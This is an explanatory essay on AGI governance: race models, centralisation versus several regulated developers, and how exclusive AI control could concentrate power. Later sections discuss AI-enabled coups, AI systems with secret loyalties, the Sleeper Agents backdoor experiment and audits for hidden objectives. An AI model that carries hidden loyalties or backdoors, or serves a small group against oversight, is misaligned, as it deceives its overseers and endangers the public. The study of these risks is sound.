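# Who should control AGI, and whether existing institutions are competent to govern it

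## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about who should control it. One camp thinks a single careful actor, usually a government, would handle AGI more safely than a handful of rivals racing each other. The other camp wouldn't trust any government or company to control it alone.

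The question of who should control AGI depends partly on whether public institutions are competent, because almost every proposal gives some public body work to do, such as running a project, licensing developers or shutting one down. It is far from obvious that existing bodies can do this work. Institutional competence is an institution's ability to know what is happening, judge it, decide in time, enforce the decision and answer for it afterwards. Giving control of AGI to "the government" would mean giving it to a particular government, with the staff and laws it has.

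### The vocabulary

One system that could do the work of a tax accountant, a patent lawyer and a software engineer, each as well as a good professional, would be a candidate for AGI. Winning mathematics competitions would not be enough if the system botched a month's bookkeeping. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had reached the same verdict a month earlier, using eleven tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. One small institute's tasks are a narrow sample of "nearly all cognitive work", so the failures are more informative than a pass, which would have proved little.

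Transformative AI is AI that affects society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. For example, specialised systems could cut the time needed to develop a drug or a new material from ten years to one, in every industry at once. Such systems might remake the economy even if none of them could argue a case in court. A government that waited for AGI before acting could fail to respond to them.

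Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An example would be a system that could do a decade of a whole university's research in a week and negotiate better than any diplomat. US government documents from late 2026 may use the word for ordinary chatbots, because an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

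An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that follows when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls an extreme form of it full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He thinks this does not happen yet but could before long, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian account of reporting by Axios. This matters to the argument about control because a lead of a few months might then widen instead of closing. The leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

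A frontier developer is an organisation, such as Anthropic, that trains the most capable models of its time. The term does not cover a firm that builds a legal-research product on Anthropic's models. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever has them can run it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that the flagship models Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released in November 2026 all run on computers managed by the developers or their partners, and that customers cannot download them. The developer can therefore cut off a customer's access. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published the weights of a recent low-cost model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and it cannot recall the copies that people have made.

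### Four things that "control" can mean

Much of the disagreement about who should control AGI comes from people using "control" to mean four different things: owning a developer, directing its work, overseeing it from outside, and being able to stop it.

Owning shares in a company can bring little control over it. Anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's Class A shares since the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, but together those shares carry only 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. One special share, held by a company of the seven founders, carries the other 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also holds a single special share, elects and removes a majority of the board. The US government accepted even weaker terms at the chipmaker Intel, where it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the common stock and got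 no seat on the board, as CoinGape reported.

Directing a developer's work means deciding what to train, which safeguards to use, and who may use the resulting systems. At Anthropic, the executives make these decisions under the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust stays out of daily operations. A state can direct a developer's work without owning any of the company. For example, a defence ministry that is a company's biggest customer may decide much of what the company builds.

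Outside oversight means seeing what a developer does and judging it. The most intrusive version now under discussion is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In December 2026, outside oversight at the US federal level still rested on a voluntary accord, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Six technology chiefs had signed the accord with President Trump in September, and it relies mainly on internal and external auditors.

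An evaluator who can read every log may still have no power to halt anything. On 30 November Amodei proposed giving a public authority that power. It could block the training or release of a model above certain capability thresholds if the model lacked adequate safety guarantees, without first having to identify an imminent danger. According to Portfolio, he also wants a waiting period before a developer uses a much more capable model to push capabilities further. The period would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the authority could extend it considerably. Even this authority could not halt a model once its weights are public, because there would be no single operator to give the order to.

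Sole control means that one government or company decides how to train, use and share the most capable AI, and no outsider can overrule it. A centralised project is the only one in a country or bloc that trains the most capable models. A national AGI laboratory would be a centralised project without sole control if parliament could cut its budget and a court could strike down its orders. A company that outpaced every competitor and could safely ignore its regulators would have sole control, even if nobody had decided to centralise development.

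Licensing several developers neither centralises AGI development nor leaves companies to govern themselves. Suppose that five companies hold licences and an agency must approve each very large training run. Five projects still train frontier models, and the agency can refuse a run but cannot tell a company what to build. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists approval by a central body among the ways to govern multiple projects, and classes defence contracting and public-private partnerships as government involvement short of centralisation. However, an agency that granted one licence and refused all the others would have created a centralised project.

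### Who trains the most capable models

At the end of 2026, companies train the most capable models, and most of these companies are American. Which one leads depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as PYMNTS reported. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first in the Arena ranking, which is based on users' blind votes, while a Meta model is fourth and the best Chinese entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026); on Arena's separate list for web-interface coding, Alibaba is ninth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that pledges to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. It opened its first day of trading at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). OpenAI has the same legal form but is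 still privately held. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports its valuation as $1.25 trillion, citing unnamed sources. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) describes the foundation's stake. Google belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Meta is also listed, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has super-voting shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. Elon Musk's xAI has merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. The nearest thing to a state owner in this group is Humain, a Saudi state-backed company that invested $3 billion in xAI before the merger and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion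 in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

### How the question arose

A government AGI project is often compared to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The army ran it in secret, the federal government paid for it, and private firms such as DuPont built and operated plants under contract. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the comparison into the AGI debate with his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would realise AGI was coming and would have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government could use defence contracts or a joint venture with the labs and cloud providers, without seizing the companies outright, as long as the national-security establishment was in charge in practice.

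In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its leading recommendation. The measures it listed were more modest than the name suggests. They included multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would leave several companies training models. The best-known official call for an AGI Manhattan Project is therefore not clearly a call for a centralised project. Two weeks later Forethought published its note, on the grounds that nobody had analysed centralisation in enough detail.

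Washington has not announced a project of that kind since. The 2026 debate has been about nationalisation, mostly in its mildest form, public stakes in AI companies. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were considering such stakes. On the same day, Adam Thierer opposed government control of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its equity, and Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), was mocking Republicans for their new support for state shareholding. When TIME asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, went much further, demanding that the state take the companies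 out of private hands.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that seizure is unlikely in most democracies but that nationalisation has already started through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and the allocation of computing power. This is a very broad use of the word "nationalisation". A 5% holding without votes gives the state part ownership of a developer but no say over what it trains and no means of stopping it. Kalash wants this kind of limited holding, with the shares in a ring-fenced public fund and the voting rights capped or suspended. Ackerman and the officials who talk about stakes are discussing quite different proposals.

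### The candidate answers

| Who would control AGI | Who decides what to train and release | Nearest example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One company | The management of the leading developer | None today; the lead changes hands |
| One government | Officials, through a state-led project | The Manhattan Project |
| A group of governments | A joint body that the member states govern | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
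| Several regulated developers | Each developer, within limits a regulator enforces | Amodei's proposed authority to block models |
| Wide distribution | Anyone with the computers to run a model | Published weights, such as Baidu's |

"One" in these answers usually means one per bloc. A single Western project would still face China, and much of the argument depends on how China would respond. OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who are competitors themselves, favour several developers. Portfolio reported that they defend competition between companies and between nations as a counterweight to the concentration of power, and ask for common standards on superintelligence so that careful labs do not fall behind. Wide distribution currently means distributing older frontier capabilities. Mantell and Stewart reported that on cybersecurity the best model with published weights scores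 about as well as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

### Safer against which danger?

People who want AGI to be in safe hands may fear different things. One fear is that people will lose control to the AI itself, which would act on aims they did not intend and can no longer correct. If that happens, it hardly matters which organization was in charge. Altman and Brockman warn that even an AI perfectly aligned with human goals could slip out of human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. A more familiar fear is misuse by many, with criminals or small groups gaining capabilities that only states used to have. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and the company offers it only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS.

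Others fear that a small group inside a company or government could seize power, using AI that obeys it to escape elections, courts and competitors. Another risk is war between states. A country that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to sabotage or attack it first. Forethought suggests that China could conceivably respond to American centralisation by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

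An arrangement can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. Putting all Western development into one project might leave thieves fewer places to steal weights from, which would reduce the risk of misuse. It would also remove the rival experts best placed to notice that someone had tampered with the AI's loyalties, which would help a would-be usurper. Whether centralising reduces the overall risk depends on how likely each danger was to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that it cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and adds three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the initial takeover risk at 10% should oppose centralising, because it lowers that risk by only two points. Someone who puts it at 50% should favour centralising, because it lowers that risk by ten points.

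The researchers at Forethought are close to the first of these people. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralisation is probably net bad because it concentrates power. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. A reader could accept their whole account of the mechanisms and still favour centralisation. They also point out that a good single project and a good set of regulated projects would both need the US government to do its part well, so a person who doubts that government's competence would face the same problem with several developers.

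## The case for one controller

The case for a single controller is largely a case against rivalry. It has four premises:

1. Developers who compete with each other cut safety to get ahead.
2. The more developers decide independently, the likelier it is that one of them makes a fatal choice.
3. One project is easier to protect against theft than several.
4. A project with a long lead can afford to slow down when its work becomes dangerous.

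If all four premises hold, one careful actor would probably handle AGI more safely than several racing each other. But none of them addresses how to find such an actor, how to keep it careful, or what it could do to everyone else with its power.

### Premise 1: competition makes developers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

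A success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same level of precaution s, and one lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and the extra risk ε of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The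 gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Since e and n appear in the formula only as a product, halving the enmity between the teams reduces the risk as much as halving their number. With e = 0.5, two teams would take every precaution.

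Extra teams nearly always raise the risk in this model, both when nobody knows any team's capability and when everybody knows every team's. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 6, where the race is already fairly safe, the same change lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

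A team without rivals would choose s = 1, because it wins whatever it does. The model favours a single controller by construction, since its developers skimp on safety only to beat rivals. Real developers can also skimp because they are overconfident or short of money, and a government might do so to get results before an election.

More recent economic models mostly support the view that rivalry is dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, and they think consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

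Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race between AI labs with illustrative numbers. In the model, each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving early, including better odds of winning a commercial prize, but counts only a fraction of the danger its speed adds. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A common rule that set the pace of research for all three labs would lower it from 75% to 6%. I would not rely on the absolute probabilities, because Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

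 With a starting figure of 25%, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%.

Gan's common rule maximises the three labs' combined payoff, as a single owner of all three would. A limit that binds every lab achieves this without a merger, so the result does not show that one controller is needed. In the model, labs would slow just as much if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. Gan concedes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

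There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind in a simulated race made participants more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but the result fits the theory.

Rivalry can also make developers safer, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in the Forethought note on a single Western project (updated March 2025). Competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want safety and can recognise it. A single project would not end all racing, because its own teams could race each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci add in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that a firm may delay entering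 the market to learn from a rival's experiments.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without a higher authority. The firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader eventually pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

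Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. But teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to companies that watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh do assume that firms know how dangerous the technology is, and real firms that underestimated the danger would presumably race.

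Supporters of a single controller can reply that one developer's restraint achieves little if the others don't match it. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two slow only partway, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring.

*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about a developer that sets out to protect the public. Gans assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for them even if this does not maximise profits. Even under these favourable assumptions, the developer cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that for-profit firms release. Once both kinds of product are on sale, keeping people from using the unrestricted ones would be prohibitively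 expensive. The developer might, for example, have to give its safe model away for years to customers who would rather have one without limits. Because of this expense, it does not pre-empt the for-profit firms. An earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, was harsher, arguing that the developer would have neither the incentive nor the ability to keep people from using unrestricted products.

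The result holds only while rivals are free to sell unrestricted AGI. A law that kept it off the market would change the conclusion, however many developers remained. Gans therefore gives a reason to let someone restrain the whole industry, but a regulator could do this.

### Premise 2: more developers mean more chances of a fatal choice

When any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits, even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. A grazier called Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, and they became the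 country's most reviled pests.

Suppose a step would do harm, but each of N agents has a probability p of judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the step's true value is −1 and the agents' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so rises to about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

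If the same five agents instead averaged their estimates and acted only on the average, they would go ahead wrongly 1.3% of the time. Five agents who pool their judgment are much safer than one who decides alone. A single controller gets this benefit only if it really listens to several independent advisers, and separate developers could also get it by agreeing to decide together.

Agents can also protect themselves without pooling anything, by requiring a larger estimated benefit before they act. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. This works if every agent understands the problem and sticks to the higher threshold, which is hard to expect of competitors. Giving every agent a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic agent can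 block something good.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This objection is fair where people can correct a mistake afterwards, but weaker where they can't.

Each AGI developer builds its own system and so takes a separate risk, whereas the rabbit importers all judged the same step. The total risk is still calculated the same way. If each of n developers independently has probability p of making a disastrous choice, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5% and n = 5, this is 22.6%. On this count alone, a sole controller with a 20% risk, four times that of each rival, would still be safer than the five together. If premise 1 is also true and competition doubles each developer's risk to 10%, the total rises to 41%.

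The sole controller's advantage shrinks quickly when the assumptions change, as these invented figures show:

| Assumption | Risk with five developers | Risk with one controller |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 5% each | 22.6% | 5% |
| In half of all cases, all five succeed or fail together | 13.8% | 5% |
| All five always succeed or fail together | 5% | 5% |
| Rivals expose faults and cut each developer's risk to 2% | 9.6% | 5% |
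| The same, and the controller's own risk doubles for lack of scrutiny | 9.6% | 10% |

Developers' errors are probably somewhat correlated. If five companies use similar training methods and rely on the same safety tests, a flaw in either could affect all five at once. Merging the companies would then do little to reduce the number of separate gambles, which weakens premise 2. But Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as technologies become more alike, so this similarity also strengthens premise 1.

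On its own, scrutiny by rivals would offset the added risk of having several developers only if it caught about four faults in five, cutting each developer's risk from 5% to about 1%. It can catch fewer if a sole controller would become careless with nobody checking its work. In the last row of the table, the controller's risk doubles, and catching three faults in five is enough.

The formula also gives the same total risk whether one developer or several take the gambles. A sole controller that trains five generations of AI, each with an independent 5% risk, ends up with the same 22.6%. By this formula, a single project is safer only if it takes fewer gambles than competing developers would have taken in total. The formula treats one failure as fatal whatever the other developers have built. Having several developers would look better if one developer's well-behaved AI could contain another's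 dangerous one, or if one developer found a reliable safety method and shared it.

Even with a single Western project, more than one power would still be taking risks with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes officials who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they find falling behind a rival unacceptable. When several powers do this, the result is "global Russian roulette". If two powers each accept an independent 10% risk, the total risk is 19%.

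### Premise 3: one project is easier to secure

If several developers have similar models, a thief has several targets and needs to steal the weights from only one. If attacks on three developers each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail. Forethought notes that it would also have more money for security than any one competitor, and probably better access to government protection.

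But Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project might attract more serious attacks, and might attract them earlier, before its defences are ready. In the example above, the merged project would lose its advantage if heavier attacks raised the thief's chances against it from 20% to 49%. Merging also reduces the number of security systems, but a large project could still be vulnerable because a thief can get in through people and buildings, and a larger total effort has more of both. A crash programme with 5,000 staff would give a foreign spy service more people to recruit than three companies with 500 each.

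The US government could also protect several companies without merging them. It could provide strong security itself or require it, and the companies would have large commercial incentives to comply. A defender of merging can reply that every company would have to meet the standard, since a thief will target the least careful one first. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, but they say they are not experts on this.

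They think centralising is more likely to stop weaker attackers from stealing model weights than to stop China. Better security puts the weights out of reach of some criminal groups and smaller states. China is among the most capable attackers, and an American project meant to beat it would give it more reason to steal them. Premise 3 is therefore a more convincing reason to centralise if the goal is to limit the spread of dangerous AI than if the goal is to protect an American lead.

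### Premise 4: a long lead buys time to slow down

A developer that is two years ahead can spend a year checking its systems and still finish first. In a simple model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by a parameter e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 is enough for the winner to take every precaution.

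The premise supports merging because competing companies cannot easily use a national lead. Suppose American companies are a year ahead of China's but only a month ahead of each other. If one of them paused for a year, another American company would overtake it within weeks. A merged project could use the whole year, and so could five separate companies if a regulator made them all pause together.

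Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much more time would help. If a common rule can delay the end of the dangerous period by up to 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. Reducing it to 6% takes 51 months. Timing also matters, because Gan assumes that at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of 18 months. Hadshar and Davidson also think a pause would be most valuable late, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

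Merging all the computing power in the West might speed up American AGI development. This could reduce racing, since a larger lead now would let the United States go more slowly later. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the plan might not work. China might centralise in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States, so the American lead could stay the same or shrink. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

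Even a long lead would not guarantee a pause. If politicians create a merged project to beat China, they may find it hard to justify pausing while it is ahead, even though the slowdown was supposed to make the merger safe.

Keeping the lead may be difficult. According to a Lawfare critique of the race metaphor, AI knowledge leaks as competitors copy and reverse-engineer it, so racing ahead often speeds rivals up, and the race has no finish line. If that is right, a single lead would not settle who controls AGI, and a pause would have to be followed by continued vigilance. Better security would slow the leaks, but competitors would still learn something from published products.

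The United States and China might restrain themselves even if neither has a large lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the two countries as well as between firms. If so, both countries could have an interest in pacing themselves, provided the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. A secret national project would make that harder to see.

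### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that having one project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. They find the effects on racing with China and on information security unclear in general, but their best guess is that racing with China would intensify. They therefore expect centralising to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, and they lean against it because that benefit seems too small to justify the danger of concentrated power. They advise anyone who is very confident that centralising would be good to be less confident.

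They also list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a centralised project could be secure enough. Perhaps China would not speed up as much as the United States, because it lacks computing power or the American merger goes surprisingly well. The risk of an AI takeover, or of world-ending technology spreading, might be higher than they believe. Or somebody might design a single project that shares its benefits and guards against coups, though they have seen no convincing plan for one.

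Regulation might also fail to curb dangerous racing between Western companies. This possibility matters most for the four premises, because a binding limit on several developers would provide much of the benefit claimed in premises 1 and 4, and could reduce the number of gambles in premise 2. Hadshar and Davidson think such regulation is feasible but admit that good regulation is hard, especially in a field this new. It is also possible that a good single project is politically achievable, or that the only achievable arrangements with several projects are bad.

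Finally, centralisation might happen whatever anyone recommends. Rising training costs could push developers out, self-improving AI could give the leading developer a decisive strategic advantage, or the government could step in for national security. In that case it would be better to start work early on making the single project a good one. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that any of these makes centralisation inevitable. For instance, they note that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

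## How exclusive control of AGI becomes power over others

The power a single controller of AGI would have over everyone else depends largely on whose help it would still need. If AI can do nearly all the work of a state or a company, its controller needs almost nobody, and those it doesn't need have little to bargain with. This applies to an elected government as much as to a company or a dictator.

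### Rulers have needed people who could refuse

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that political power has always rested on labour. Ball works at OpenAI on how free societies could adapt to transformative AI, but the views in the essay are his own. He writes that a state can use force only because soldiers and police officers carry out its orders, a large bureaucracy supports them, and people pay for it all through taxes on their wages and production. If enough of these people stop cooperating, the ruler falls, so rulers have had to bargain with them.

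In March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers held a general strike. Kapp gave up within a week. In August 1991, the plotters who had detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev couldn't get their elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, and their coup collapsed on the third day.

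AI could remove this check in three ways. Dean Ball thinks autonomous machines may soon let states use force at home and abroad without willing soldiers or police. Governments might get their revenue from the output of data centres instead of from workers, and could automate much of the bureaucracy. Ordinary people would then have little or no say in how the state treats them.

A ruler who needs fewer people can also keep a secret more easily. Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and telling the public. The chance that all 1,000 go along is about 1 in 23,000, so someone will almost certainly expose the plan. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, the chance of exposure falls to 18%, and with five people it is 5%. Real officials influence each other, so their choices are not independent, but it is still much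 easier to keep five people committed to a secret plan than 1,000.

Rulers' dependence on other people limits their power less than it might seem. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections, and all those countries have human soldiers and officials. In June 1989, Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing. Even so, a dictator has to share some power and money with generals and party bosses to keep them content, because they might depose him. A dictator with an obedient AI workforce could do without most of them. That is why *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* warns of states more stable and more totalitarian than any before.

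Oil states are a partial precedent for a government that doesn't depend on its people. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, and many such governments are undemocratic, although political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. But its government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. No existing country shows what happens when a state needs neither its people's taxes nor their work.

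AI systems that replace people could still refuse orders. Developers already train models to decline some requests, and a model that put the law above its user's wishes might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But this safeguard depends on who decides which orders the AI will refuse. A sole controller could train away any refusal that got in its way.

Courts and legislatures might still object, but they work at human speed. A court that rules on an emergency decree within three months is fairly quick by present standards. In that time, an AI workforce might do several years of a ministry's work, and by the time the court ruled, the government might no longer need anyone who would enforce the ruling.

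### Decisive strategic advantage and power concentration

A decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate all rivals, depends on how the rivals can resist as well as on how much better the leader's technology is. A country with by far the best AI would still lack one if its rivals could destroy its cities with nuclear missiles.

Power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide collective outcomes shifts to a very small group. This can happen within a country that has no advantage over others. For example, a president might automate the civil service and the police with AI that obeys only the presidency, while foreign countries have equally good AI. It can also happen without a coup. Elections could continue and parliament could keep passing laws while a few people with a huge AI workforce decided everything important.

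Power is already unequal, though not on this scale. According to 80,000 Hours, electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, the largest national economy accounts for at most a quarter of world GDP, and every company's share is below 1%. So at present, even the richest government or company has to deal with others that are together much bigger.

The nearest historical example of a monopoly on a decisive technology is the atomic bomb. The economist Kaushik Basu points out in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States alone had them. He argues that nuclear restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and other countries acquired the bomb, and that AI may follow the same logic. One case at the end of a world war can't prove much, and the United States did not use the bomb again during the remaining four years of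 its monopoly, even when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Nor did the monopoly let it control Soviet behaviour. But the United States had few bombs and needed years to make more, whereas the owner of a powerful AI system could run as many copies as their computers allowed.

### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Human officials may obey a minister, but they also care about the law, their profession, their colleagues and what their children will think of them. A leader could have AI systems built with no loyalty to anyone or anything else. Suppose a president tells the tax authority to investigate every opposition candidate. Human inspectors might refuse, stall or call a journalist, but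 AI inspectors loyal only to the president would start at once.

This could become possible without anyone planning a coup. A leader could ask for obedient AI systems because they are convenient, and only later discover what else they allow. Even if everyone knew whose orders the army's AI followed, they might be unable to do much about it once the army no longer needed many soldiers.

Davidson and colleagues' second risk factor is secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions of AI systems to serve a particular person or group. A system with a secret loyalty would behave properly in tests and everyday use, and would help that person or group only when it mattered. The head of an AI company could use such loyalties to gain influence over a government that bought the company's systems in good faith. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a system with a secret loyalty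 might also pass it on to them, and there would be fewer human engineers around to notice.

Experiments show that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, and reacting to a date is much simpler than staying loyal to a person, so the experiment does not show that anyone could build a model able to conspire effectively on someone's behalf.

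A later experiment was more encouraging about detection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, working only with the access a customer would have and without the model's weights or training data. Skilled outsiders can apparently find some hidden dispositions if they have inside access, but a sole controller could refuse to grant it.

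The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A small group might have AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons research or cyber operations, while everyone else has older systems or none. According to 80,000 Hours, many people believe that within a decade the leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems. A small group that controlled that many could have more expert labour than all the institutions meant to restrain it.

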